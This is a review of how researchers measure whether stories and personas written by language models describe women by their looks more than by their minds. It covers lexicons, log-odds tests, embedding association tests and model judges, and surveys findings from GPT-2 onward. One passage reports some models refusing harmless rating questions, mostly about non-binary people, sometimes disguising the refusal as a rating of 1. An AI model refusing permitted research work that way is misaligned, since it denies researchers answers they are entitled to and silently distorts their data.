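Studies of stories often score a word by how close its vector is to those of words in a lexicon about appearance. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (Huang, Brahman and colleagues, 2021) uses the word's average cosine similarity to all the words in the lexicon. For example, if the lexicon is "beautiful", "slender" and "pretty", and the similarities for "willowy" are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, its appearance score is 0.5. An unrelated word such as "radar" might score 0.05.

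Before scoring a text, a program has to work out which words describe which character. Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, did this for stories by GPT-3.5 and by people on Reddit. They used one program to group all the names and pronouns that refer to the same character, and treated the character with the most mentions as the protagonist. They inferred the protagonist's gender from the pronouns. A second program picks out the adjectives and verbs attached to each mention, and the story's score is the average of those words' scores. "Ruth was not pretty" and "Ruth was pretty" therefore get nearly the same score, since both attach "pretty" to Ruth.

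A description can imply a trait without using any related word, as "Ruth cried" may suggest weakness. Huang, Brahman and colleagues tried to detect such implications in stories generated by GPT-2, using COMeT, a model that infers unstated facts about everyday events. COMeT inferred, for example, that a character who cooked for a partner was friendly. The researchers first replaced names and pronouns with placeholders to keep the character's gender from affecting the inferences. This mostly hid the gender, which a separate classifier could identify from the altered sentences only 57 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that COMeT's own biases may still affect its inferences.

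Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz compared the closeness of word embeddings with people's ratings of how pleasant, active and powerful words are. The rank correlations were only 0.35, 0.53 and 0.34. One likely reason is that opposites appear in similar sentences, so "weak" lies near "strong". Another method averages the embeddings of words at one end of a scale, subtracts the average for the other end, and scores each word by how far it lies along the resulting line. This raised the correlations to 0.79, 0.71 and 0.76.

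The better method needs a scale with two opposite ends, as power has. Appearance has no such scale, because "ugly" is as much about looks as "beautiful" is. Appearance and intellect scores therefore usually rest on plain closeness between words, and the check covered neither score. The appearance score may also be circular. If the text used to train the embeddings already focused on women's looks, words such as "nurse" or "gentle" may lie near "beautiful" for that reason alone, and a story could get a higher appearance score without describing anyone's looks.

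### The log-odds test

The log-odds test compares how often every word occurs in two sets of texts and ranks the words by how strongly they distinguish one set from the other. It can therefore identify words that a lexicon would miss because its compiler didn't think of them.

The odds of a word are its frequency divided by one minus its frequency. In the simplest version, the score is the logarithm of the word's odds in the first set minus the logarithm of its odds in the second. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) sets out this version before using a better one. The simple version fails for rare words. If "willowy" occurs three times in descriptions of women and never in descriptions of men, the difference is infinite.

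The usual remedy, which Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn published in 2008, is to add a prior, a number of imaginary occurrences, to both counts. Write *y* for the count of the word in each set, *n* for the number of words in the set, α for the word's prior and α₀ for the total of all the priors. The difference is:

> δ = ln( (y₁ + α) ÷ (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α) ) − ln( (y₂ + α) ÷ (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α) )

The variance of δ is approximately 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α). Dividing δ by the square root of this variance gives a z-score, which measures how large the difference is compared with the noise.

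In an invented example, "beautiful" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words about women and 6 times in 10,000 words about men. The prior is 2 for this word and 1,000 in total.

- For women, the odds are 32 ÷ 10,968, or about 0.00292.
- For men, they are 8 ÷ 10,992, or about 0.00073.
- The difference between the logarithms is about 1.39, so the odds for women are four times as high. The raw counts differ by a factor of five, and the prior has pulled this in a little.
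- The variance is 1/32 + 1/8, or about 0.156. Its square root is 0.395, and 1.39 ÷ 0.395 gives a z of about 3.5.

By the usual standard, a z beyond 1.96 is statistically significant, and "beautiful" is well above that. "Willowy" occurs 3 times for women and never for men, with a prior of 0.2 because it is rarer in general. Its log-odds difference is 2.77, twice that of "beautiful", but its variance is 5.3, so z is only 1.2, and three occurrences are too few to conclude anything.

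Researchers choose the prior in different ways. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) adds the same small constant for every word. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which looked for words that distinguish male from female streamers, based each word's prior on its frequency in a larger background collection. Using background frequencies does more to keep common words from dominating the list. The test is still used on newer models, and *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) applied it in a study of machine-written fiction that included GPT-5. It also suits persona studies, in which researchers compare portraits of a marked group with portraits of the unstated default.

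The z-score treats each occurrence of a word as independent evidence, which suits generated text badly. A model given the same prompt a hundred times may return much the same sketch each time, and one long story may use "beautiful" ten times. Counting the sketches that contain a word, instead of its occurrences, avoids part of the problem. A researcher who tests 5,000 words should also expect a couple of hundred to pass 1.96 by chance. Someone still has to read the list, because "beautiful", "pregnant" and "sister" may all rank high for women, but only "beautiful" is about looks.

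### The embedding association test and its effect size

The association score in the novels study is a variant of the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. They modelled it on two-key sorting tasks like those Vaes and colleagues used with photographs of women. The test uses cosines between embeddings instead of a person's reaction times.

*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) gives the formulas. The full test takes four lists of words. Let X be female words, Y male words, A appearance words and B intellect words. For each word *w* in X or Y:

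> s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B
>
> d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A positive *d* means that the female words lean more towards appearance, relative to intellect, than the male words do, and a negative *d* means the opposite. To test whether chance could produce the result, researchers shuffle the words of X and Y into new pairs of equal lists. The one-sided p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a larger difference than the real one. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) explains that when *d* is negative, a p-value above 0.95 indicates that the association is significant in that direction.

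Suppose *s* is 0.10 for "she", 0.14 for "woman", −0.02 for "he" and 0.02 for "man". The means are 0.12 for the women's words and 0 for the men's, the standard deviation of all four numbers is 0.063, and *d* is 1.9, close to its maximum of 2. Dividing all four numbers by ten makes the gap between women and men tiny but leaves *d* at 1.9. The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists separate, so it can be large even when the difference in closeness is very small. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

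Researchers also can't tell from *d* whether words for women have moved closer to "beautiful" or farther from "clever", because both raise it equally. Comparisons between models need care as well, because each model's cosine similarities span a different range. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) measured gender associations in 12 models, from word2vec to one of OpenAI's commercial embedding models. It therefore compared words only within each model and then averaged the results.

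The bigger limitation for generated text is that the test measures associations in a set of embeddings. With ready-made embeddings, those associations come from the text they were trained on, not from the stories a chatbot writes today. To measure the stories, a researcher has to train embeddings on them, as Luo and colleagues did with novels, and a handful of short sketches is not enough text. Luo and colleagues also caution that scores from embeddings with different amounts of training may not be comparable.

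### More about looks, or looks in place of a mind?

All these methods can show that descriptions of women contain more appearance words. Objectification, in the sense of reducing someone to her appearance, is a stronger claim because it implies that details about her looks have replaced other information about her. These invented portraits show the difference.

| Portrait | Length in words | Appearance words | Words about plans, opinions and thought |
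|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Ruth, long version | 200 | 8 | 9 |
| Ruth, short version | 100 | 8 | 1 |

An appearance lexicon gives a count of 8 for each version of Ruth's portrait and 2 for Paul's. But only the short version replaces description of her mind with description of her looks. The long version contains more about her mind than Paul's portrait does about his, so the description of her looks is an addition. Nussbaum drew this distinction with the remark about sending pictures to an interview.

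Dividing by length can mislead. The long version of Ruth's portrait has 4.5 mind words per hundred and Paul's has 6, so comparing rates alone would make Ruth's seem worse, even though it has 50% more mind words in total. Researchers need both rates and counts per portrait, along with separate lexicons for appearance, thought and feelings. It is simpler to ask the model for portraits of exactly 100 words, because at a fixed length every word about hair takes the place of a word about something else.

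### Why hate-speech detectors miss compliments

Companies already run programs that look for dehumanising language. Whether these programs would also detect objectification depends on how they define dehumanisation. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 model turn the broad idea of hate-based rhetoric into explicit, measurable definitions. One draft defines dehumanisation as comparing a group to animals, vermin or disease. The other covers any description that equates people with something non-human, including objects and machines, and implies inferiority. It gives "Women are breeding machines" as an example.

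A detector built on either draft definition would have no basis for flagging "The new surgeon was stunning, with green eyes." The sentence doesn't compare her to anything or imply that she is inferior, and it is about one woman, not women as a group. This isn't a flaw in the definitions, which were written for hate speech, but a model's stories may still contain objectification even if such a detector flags nothing.

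A program that checks one sentence at a time can detect a comparison to a rat, but it cannot detect an omission, and objectification by compliment consists partly in what the text leaves out. Adding more insults to the list would therefore not solve the problem. A usable definition has to cover the whole description and what the user asked for. For example, if the user asked who runs the harbour, it might flag a description that praises a character's looks but gives her no decision, opinion or aim.

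Such definitions are hard to write. An expert scored the two drafts and a definition from an earlier paper on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave all three a 1 for clarity.

### Human annotators

People can judge a passage in context, though they need instructions about borderline cases. For *Detecting Objectifying Language in Online Professor Reviews*, Waller and Gorman (2020) collected student comments from RateMyProfessors, a website that until 2018 let students mark a professor as "hot" with a chili pepper. They counted a review as objectifying if it described the professor's physical appearance, demeanour, clothing or resemblance to someone, whether the description was flattering or rude.

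Their rules show which comments are hard to classify. A student's comment that they would marry the professor counts as objectifying because the fantasy suggests attraction. "He is a math god!" does not count because it may be about expertise. "He has the cutest accent" counts, but a complaint that an accent was hard to understand counts only if it is personally insulting.

Two annotators using these rules agreed well. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.801 for whole reviews and 0.785 for the exact passages. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules capture objectification. Waller and Gorman's definition is closer to "mentions the professor's looks or manner" than to reducing someone to a body.

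Waller and Gorman labelled 4,050 reviews by hand and trained two programs to label another 359,000. They tested the programs on 600 reviews, half of which the programs had labelled differently. Fewer than half of the reviews that each program flagged were objectifying, and each program found less than a quarter of the objectifying reviews. When Waller and Gorman discarded every review that the programs labelled differently, the programs found all the remaining objectifying reviews, and 72 per cent of their flags were right. But this meant discarding about 14,150 reviews, more than the 8,573 that both programs labelled objectifying. The discarded reviews included "has a nice smile" and a compliment on how a man looks in suits. This procedure removes the subtle cases, which matter most for a sketch like Ruth's.

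The study also found that 21.0 per cent of male professors had at least one such review, compared with 18.4 per cent of female professors. Rosen's earlier analysis of the chili peppers found the reverse, with 27.8 per cent of women and 22.7 per cent of men marked as hot. Waller and Gorman think the difference may arise because writing a comment takes more effort than clicking a button, and note that their count also includes insults. Two reasonable measures of attention to professors' looks on the same website therefore give opposite results about which sex gets more of it.

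### Language models as judges

Human annotation is slow, so many researchers now use another language model to do it. *Speak Your Mind* (2025) had a model score text continuations from 1 to 5 on several scales, including one for agency and competence and one for undue focus on looks, body or sexualisation. The portraits of Ruth show why separate scales are a good idea, but in this rubric the top score for appearance also requires a focus on "actions, agency, or substantive traits", so the two scales partly measure the same thing.

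*Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) tested how closely two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, matched people's judgements of whether tweets were sexist. Six people, three women and three men from three age groups, had already judged each tweet. When the models were not told to answer as a particular kind of person, their answers correlated with the six people's combined view at 0.59 and 0.61. The correlations were slightly higher with the women's view (0.55 and 0.56) than with the men's (0.52 and 0.54).

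These gaps are small, and the models are old and small by current standards. The evidence is clearer that a popular remedy, giving the model personas, is a poor substitute for asking a panel of people. Telling Llama to answer as, for example, a woman aged 23 to 45 made its answers match people's less closely, both overall and for the groups it was supposed to imitate. For Gemini, personas helped slightly in one set-up and hurt in the others.

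The prompt in this study told the models to answer yes if a tweet was sexist, described a sexist scene or criticised sexist behaviour. That makes sense for finding tweets about sexism, but a judge with the same instructions would flag both a story that condemns a man for leering and one that takes his side.

Checking one model's labels against another's gives only limited reassurance that the labels are correct. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro label the same posts using their definitions of hate-based rhetoric. Kappa was between 0.59 and 0.68, lower than the kappa between Waller and Gorman's two annotators. Models that learned from similar text may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

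### Descriptions that only look neutral

Removing names and pronouns from a text before a judge scores it may not keep the judge's own stereotypes out of the result, because a judge who reads about an hourglass figure, for example, will probably still guess the person's gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) collected 316 physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", from language models, people and novels. They asked 304 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each feature. In 14,706 ratings, 53 per cent of the descriptions were significantly more strongly linked to one gender than to the others.

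The ratings also raise a problem for appearance lexicons. On average, people linked the descriptions more with women than with men. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations: their collection may contain too many feminine features, or people may describe women's bodies more. Any list that includes "voluptuous" but not "broad-shouldered" will match more words in texts about women, even if men get as much physical description. The relationship between the ratings for women and men depended heavily on the source of the descriptions. Among descriptions that people wrote, those linked to women were seldom linked to men (a correlation of −0.61), but among those from novels the correlation was positive (0.27).

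Wan and colleagues then asked 16 models the same question. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.67, and GPT-OSS-20B did worst, at 0.17. As a group, the models matched human ratings less closely for men than for women. Their ratings also clustered nearer the middle of the scale than people's did, so using a model as the judge may understate a real difference between two sets of portraits.

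Some models refused to answer, mostly when the question was about a non-binary person, and some of them refused by giving the lowest rating, 1. In a table of scores, that looks the same as a firm judgement that the feature is very unlikely. Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues had a similar problem and counted refusals as votes that a tweet was sexist, an assumption they say needs further study. Anyone who uses a model to score sexualised text will get more refusals on the most explicit passages, and has to decide how to treat them before calculating an average.

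## Do model-written stories describe women by looks more than by mind?

Stories by OpenAI's older models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 link beauty and sex with women more than with men. The difference, measured in studies from 2021 to 2024, is small and also appears in stories by people. The results for women's minds are mixed. Heroines tend to have less power than heroes, but in the GPT-3 stories they scored at least as high on intellect. In a recent set of chatbot stories, heroines have rich inner lives but few plans.

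### The adjective test in the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI looked for this pattern when it introduced GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the model openings such as "He was very" and "She would be described as", and generated 800 continuations of each, 50 tokens long. They used a program to pick out the adjectives and adverbs, then looked for the words most skewed towards one pronoun.

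"Beautiful" occurred 158 times with female pronouns and "gorgeous" 28 times, while the average word occurred 23.9 times. The female top ten also included "petite", "pregnant", "bubbly" and "naughty". The male top ten included "large", "lazy", "fantastic", "eccentric" and "jolly". The women's list leans towards looks and bodies, but none of the ten words for men means clever or ambitious. Brown and colleagues concluded only that the words for men covered a wider range, and they called the analysis preliminary.

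A different test in the same paper did find a link between men and ability. The researchers gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83 per cent of them a male word was a more probable continuation than a female one. Adding "competent" before the occupation increased this bias. The average log ratio of female to male probability fell from −1.11 to −2.14. If these are natural logarithms, a male word went from about three times as probable as a female word to more than eight times. Adding "incompetent" instead made almost no difference (−1.15).

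Other developers repeated the adjective test on their own models. *GLaM* (2021) reports that "pretty" was the top word after "She" for Google's GLaM and did not make the top ten for "He". The paper also quotes the phrase "She was very pretty and very accomplished". A weakness of this kind of count is that the phrase adds one to the total for "pretty" even though it also describes the woman as accomplished. An opening like "She was very" almost requires an adjective, so the test can't show whether a remark about looks has replaced anything else.

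*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a more encouraging result for a model by Microsoft and Nvidia. Of the 100 adjectives that occurred most often with male words and the 100 that occurred most often with female words, almost 80 were the same. This doesn't contradict the GPT-3 result, because "beautiful" could be on both lists and still occur ten times as often with "she".

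### Very short stories by GPT-2

A model writing a story can mention a character's looks or leave them out. For their study of implied traits, Huang, Brahman and colleagues further trained GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, on 98,161 very short stories about daily life. They then had it write 9,796 stories from titles and compared these with stories people had written for the same titles. GPT-2's stories averaged only 37 tokens, about the length of two sentences in this paragraph.

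The traits that the program COMeT inferred for male protagonists were closer to words about intellect, and those for female protagonists were closer to words about appearance. Both differences also existed in the human stories, but the difference in appearance was larger in GPT-2's stories.

The motives inferred for women's actions also had more to do with the body, sex and family, and those for men's with leisure, money, power, risk and death. Men's links with risk and death appeared in GPT-2's stories but not in the human ones. GPT-2's heroines were also more likely than its heroes to make other characters feel good.

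Huang, Brahman and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the protagonist's gender from inferred traits, feelings and motives alone. It was right 68 per cent of the time, which they took as a sign of significant bias. But GPT-2 wrote 3,619 stories about men and 2,078 about women, so always guessing "male" would be right 64 per cent of the time. Unless the researchers tested the classifier on equal numbers of each, it did only slightly better than that.

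### The same opening sentence, with a heroine or a hero

A story about a woman may mention looks more often simply because it has a different plot. Lucy and Bamman (2021) addressed this problem in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*. They took 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary English-language novels and chose ten sentences about each, none containing "he" or "she". GPT-3 (davinci) continued each sentence five times, producing more than 100,000 stories. For comparison, they used the passages that followed the same sentences in the novels.

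Given the same opening, GPT-3 sometimes made a character a man in one story and a woman in another. One opening, from a book by Mahasweta Devi, was "Douloti understood some and didn't understand some." In one continuation Douloti is "he" and doesn't care to understand, and in another Douloti is "she" and notices another woman's sympathy. Lucy and Bamman collected 7,334 stories that they could pair this way. Since both stories in a pair start from the same words, a consistent difference between them must come from what GPT-3 associates with men and women.

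They first used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together. It found 50 groups, which together account for all the text, so the average group has a share of 2 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points larger each group's share was in stories with a heroine.

| Group of words | All GPT-3 stories | Pairs with the same opening |
|---|---|---|
| Family ("baby", "sister", "mom") | +1.4 | +0.7 |
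| Appearance ("hair", "face", "eyes") | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Politics ("government", "president") | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War ("soldier", "enemy", "battle") | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Machines ("ship", "pilot", "computer") | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The differences are smaller in the pairs, so the opening sentences explain some of the pattern in the full set, but most of the appearance difference remains. A rise of 0.6 points is fairly large for a group of average size. However, the appearance group includes the words "woman", "girl" and "women", which any story about a woman is likely to use more, so part of the difference may be unrelated to looks.

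Lucy and Bamman then scored the adjectives and verbs attached to each main character in GPT-3's stories. The words for women scored higher on appearance and those for men scored higher on power, and both differences held up in the pairs. Contrary to the stereotype, female characters usually had the highest intellect scores, but in the pairs the difference between women and men was too small to distinguish from chance.

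### When the opening gives a woman power

When the first sentence of a GPT-3 story showed a character doing something powerful, this had little effect on how powerful the character was in the rest of the story. Lucy and Bamman tested this by picking out stories whose opening made the character the doer of a high-power verb, using a list of such verbs that other researchers had compiled for studying films. Characters who were not men and whose openings contained a high-power verb still had less power on average than male characters overall, including men whose openings contained no such verb.

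Verbs of thought worked better. When the opening had the character interpret, summarise or critique something, the descriptions that followed scored higher on intellect.

Stories were also more likely to stay on their opening topic when it fit a stereotype about the main character's gender, as with politics for men and family for women.

These results concern the effect of one verb in one sentence, which is a weak instruction. GPT-3 davinci also lacked the alignment training that makes later chatbots follow requests. Lucy and Bamman thought that more targeted prompts might work where the verb had not. A user today can, for example, ask for a heroine who commands a fleet throughout the story.

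Later papers sometimes overstate these results. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of animal stories, says Lucy and Bamman showed that GPT-3 described female characters primarily by their appearance. Lucy and Bamman showed only that the words for women were closer to appearance than the words for men. None of these studies compared the space a story gives to its heroine's looks with the space it gives to everything else about her.

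### Do models copy human writers or exaggerate?

GPT-2 exaggerated the appearance gap in the human stories, whereas Lucy and Bamman found gaps of similar size in GPT-3's stories and in novels. The largest comparison, published by Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz in 2024, used 97,219 prompts and 272,600 human stories from a Reddit forum where users post a premise and others reply with stories. The researchers added 206,226 stories by GPT-3.5, which they told to write 500 words that other Reddit users would like and upvote.

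Across the whole collection, each score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. These are the averages for stories told in the third person:

| Score | Heroes, human writers | Heroines, human writers | Heroes, GPT-3.5 | Heroines, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Intellect | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Power | −0.38 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

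Human writers and GPT-3.5 both linked heroines more with appearance, and less with intellect and power, than heroes. The appearance gap was 0.14 for human writers and 0.20 for GPT-3.5. The intellect gap was much smaller, at 0.04 and 0.07. All the differences are statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of stories even a tiny difference would be.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen story with a heroine has a higher appearance score than a randomly chosen story with a hero about 54 per cent of the time when people wrote the stories, and about 57 per cent of the time when GPT-3.5 did. The hero's story has the higher intellect score about 51 per cent of the time for people and 53 per cent for GPT-3.5. With no bias, each figure would be 50 per cent, so the differences are too small for anyone to detect by reading a few stories.

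On these figures, every gap in the table was wider in GPT-3.5's stories than in people's. But Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz didn't test whether the gaps differ between people and the model, and they describe the two sets of biases as similar. When a prompt was about a woman, GPT-3.5 mostly kept her as the protagonist, while people more often switched to someone else. The heroines in the two sets of stories may therefore appear in different kinds of plot, a difference that Lucy and Bamman's pairs would have ruled out.

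GPT-3.5 wrote less about everyone's looks than human writers did, so even its heroines have a lower appearance score (−0.13) than human writers' heroes (0.22). Its heroines also have far more power than those heroes. A reader who swapped one Reddit story for one by GPT-3.5 would probably find less emphasis on the heroine's looks. Only someone who compared many heroines with many heroes would notice the wider gap between them in GPT-3.5's stories, and that comparison matters most for a company that publishes thousands of model-written stories.

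All three studies measured appearance with word lists for "beautiful" and "sexual" compiled by Fast and colleagues, so their agreement is less impressive than it seems. If those lists favour words used for women, as appearance lexicons can, all three results are biased in the same direction. In an exploratory analysis of characters in novels, Wan and colleagues found that physical descriptions of men and women were about equally distinctive of their gender, so lists of words for beauty and sex may miss much of what novelists write about men's bodies. The three studies support the claim that stories emphasise beauty more for women than for men, but are weaker evidence that stories give women more physical description overall.

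The intellect result is also fragile. The figures in the table come from traits that COMeT inferred. When the researchers instead used the verbs and adjectives in the stories, heroines again scored higher on appearance and lower on dominance, which is much like power, but the researchers don't list intellect among the differences that reappeared.

### Feelings for women and plans for men

More recent stories suggest a different contrast. For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete stories about people with South African names. They collected the texts between September 2025 and February 2026, almost all from the free versions. One prompt began with the character getting out of bed, and the other with them collecting a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. The researchers sent both prompts to each chatbot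 for each of twelve names, for a total of 96 requests.

McKenna and Tshuma compared the plans, institutional futures, feelings and relationships that the stories gave women and men. In their account, the chatbots gave women emotional depth and obligations to others, while men got projects. Grok's story about Nompilo Tshuma describes a weight in her chest, a rooster that crows at the wrong time and a text message from a former lover, but gives her no career. Its story about Schalk, an Afrikaner man, gives him a full bursary to study mechanical engineering at Stellenbosch and a list of plans for the coming year. ChatGPT's Jacobus, another Afrikaner, imagines working on solar projects in five years and running his own company in ten.

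McKenna and Tshuma found the same division between parents in nearly all the stories, whatever the family's race. Fathers were stoic, smelled of engine oil and nodded quietly, while mothers cried, embraced people and said aloud what the story was about.

McKenna and Tshuma present their exploratory study as suggestive. They give no counts, so readers can't tell how many women had plans or how many men had none. They also grouped ambiguous names, such as Jean, with the women's. The most striking contrast is between Nompilo, a Black woman, and Schalk, a white man. When ChatGPT wrote about Mthokozisi Sithole, a Black man, it gave him half-written poems, a business idea and goals that felt too big, and had him whisper encouragement to himself. McKenna and Tshuma use him as an example of racial bias, because he has hopes while Schalk has a timetable. But he also has an inner life, which weakens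 the idea that the chatbots reserve that for women.

The two prompts may have added to the contrast. Nompilo's story seems to come from the prompt about getting out of bed and Schalk's from the one about the certificate, and a young man who has just finished school has an obvious reason to make plans. Jean is a fairer comparison with Schalk because her story also starts from the certificate. She has three distinctions and a plan too, which is to run free workshops on managing money for families in townships. She promises her family that she will always be at the same table. Her plan is for other people's benefit, as Manne's account of women as human givers would predict.

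### Do these stories deny women a mind?

If McKenna and Tshuma's reading is right, it counts against the claim that models write women as people without minds. In Grok's story, Nompilo has plenty of what psychologists call experience, meaning feeling, but little agency. We learn what she hears, remembers and regrets, which is the reverse of what Nussbaum called denial of subjectivity, but she makes no plans. They describe the difference between men and women in the stories as "who has a future and who has a feeling", and think the prose about women may even be better written.

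In experiments by Gray and colleagues, focusing on someone's body led people to see that person as having less agency and more capacity for experience. But McKenna and Tshuma did not examine appearance, and the passages they quote about Nompilo and Jean don't dwell on it. A model can give a heroine feelings in place of plans without objectifying her, perhaps because much fiction about women is about love and family. ChatGPT's story for the name Sioux McKenna was of that kind, with a flat overlooking Central Park and a recurring dream about a mysterious man. When McKenna repeated the prompt while logged in to her own account, a little information about her was enough for ChatGPT to write instead about a researcher in Makhanda who works on students' theses and thinks about a seminar.

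Counts of emotion words partly support the idea that models give heroines more feeling. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) counted these words in narratives by multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Most models used more emotion words for female characters, but Gemini used more for male characters, and a small model called Janus-7B treated the two about equally.

The older story studies provide limited evidence about characters' experience. Huang, Brahman and colleagues found that GPT-2's heroes and heroines had equally pleasant and equally intense feelings overall, but this doesn't show how much of the story was about those feelings. In the GPT-WritingPrompts stories, the words for heroines were more pleasant and calmer than those for heroes, which also doesn't show whether heroines felt more.

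Agency should be divided into intellect and power, because a character can be clever without having any say in what happens. In GPT-3's stories, women scored at least as high as men on intellect. In GPT-3.5's, they scored slightly lower on intellect, and the power gap was twice as large. Together with the recent chatbot stories, this suggests that model-written heroines more often lack control over events than the ability to think, so "denies women a mind" is too strong. A clever heroine with no control over events is still badly portrayed, but writing more about her intelligence would not fix that.

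### Traits and settings in newer models

Two recent studies used larger samples or newer models but measured something other than looks. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), Kumar, Gautam and colleagues had six models write 23,400 texts. The models were GPT-5 nano, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 3 1B and Falcon-Mamba 7B. Each text is a paragraph of a work document, such as a teacher's lesson plan, though the paper calls it a story. The prompt told the model to write as a man, a woman or a person of unstated gender in one of 50 occupations in India, and usually gave that person a personality.

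The bias score depends on two lists of about 200 words each. The male list includes "ambitious", "assertive" and "engineer", and the female list includes "nurturing", "cooperative" and "caregiver". The researchers turned the words into short sentences and averaged the embeddings for each list. Then:

> sentence score = cosine with the male average − cosine with the female average

A text gets the score of its most extreme sentence in either direction, and a positive score means that sentence is closer to the male stereotype. The score does not measure appearance, and of the female examples in the paper's main text, only "graceful" comes close to describing looks. A high score is also not always bad for women, because an assertive, ambitious text in a woman's voice scores as male-stereotypical even though it gives her the agency that Nompilo lacked.

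Male personas moved the score towards the male list and female personas moved it towards the female list, with a larger shift for male personas. When the prompt included no personality, every model's texts leaned towards the male list in both languages, and the lean was stronger in Hindi for five of the six models. This lean is less surprising in work documents than it would be in fiction, since "decisive" and "engineer" are words about work.

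Personality often mattered more than gender. Telling a model that the writer was manipulative or psychopathic moved the text towards the male list. Agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness did the same, by about as much, while openness and emotionality moved texts towards the female list. These results do not clearly support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that dark traits increase stereotyping and kinder ones reduce it. Given these effects, a user who asks for an emotional heroine may change the story more through the word "emotional" than by making the character a woman.

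*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) used the log-odds test to compare stories about male and female characters by Qwen-3-8B, a small Chinese model. "Forest" and "river" were more typical of stories about male characters, and "kitchen" and "garden" were more typical of stories about female characters. This fits the older finding that models place women at home, but it describes settings rather than characters' looks or minds.

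### The missing test of current models

A search of research preprints found no 2026 study that compared how much stories by current frontier models describe women's and men's looks. The nearest recent evidence comes from *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), in which three models wrote persuasive messages aimed at American men or women. Words typical of the messages to men included "smart", "effective" and "adventure", while those typical of the messages to women included "warm", "friendly" and "beautiful". But these messages were written for women, not about them, and "beautiful" may describe a place or an idea rather than the reader.

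Reviews of the field still depend on the old results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) relies on the GPT-2 study for the claim that models emphasise women's appearance and men's intelligence, and on Lucy and Bamman's study of GPT-3 stories for differences in theme.

Newer models may not behave the same way, because another finding from that period has already reversed. GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote about men more than women. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had ChatGPT write 2,102 stories about people in various professions. Half the professions were stereotypically male, and 66 per cent of the main characters were women. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found that the numbers of men and women across occupations differed by only about 2 per cent in stories from models including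 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Experimental Narratives* (Begus, 2023) compared 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with stories by people. The prompts followed the myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor who falls in love with his statue. The models wrote more female characters than the human writers did. A quarter of the models' stories had a woman as the creator, and a quarter of GPT-4's stories featured a same-sex couple. But Begus judged that both models still showed some gender bias in how they described their protagonists.

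Standard bias tests can't fill the gap either. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories, notes that these tests seldom measure what models do in long narratives. It cites a 2025 study that compared standard bias scores with measures taken from longer texts, including bedtime stories, and found no significant correlation. A new model could therefore do well on a multiple-choice test about stereotypes and still write stories that describe women more by their looks than by their minds.

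## How do invented personas of women vary with race, age and occupation?

A persona is a short description of an invented person. Researchers have language models write large numbers of them, for example to stand in for people in surveys. Since a persona has no plot, nearly every word in it describes someone. In personas from 2022 and 2023, the words that set women apart depended heavily on the race given in the prompt. The models described Asian women as petite, Latina women as having curves and Black women as strong. Personas of men also dwelt on looks, so the models did not simply describe women by their bodies and men by their minds.

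### Personas from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (in December 2022) and GPT-4 (in May 2023) to describe men, women and nonbinary people of five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White). The six prompts ranged from a plain "Describe a Black woman" to a long request for a first-person paragraph that would convince readers, without saying so, that a member of the group had written it. They acknowledge that the long prompt arguably encourages stereotypes, but they found no significant differences between prompts in the most distinctive words. Each model answered each prompt 15 times for each of the 15 groups, which produced 2,700 personas in total.

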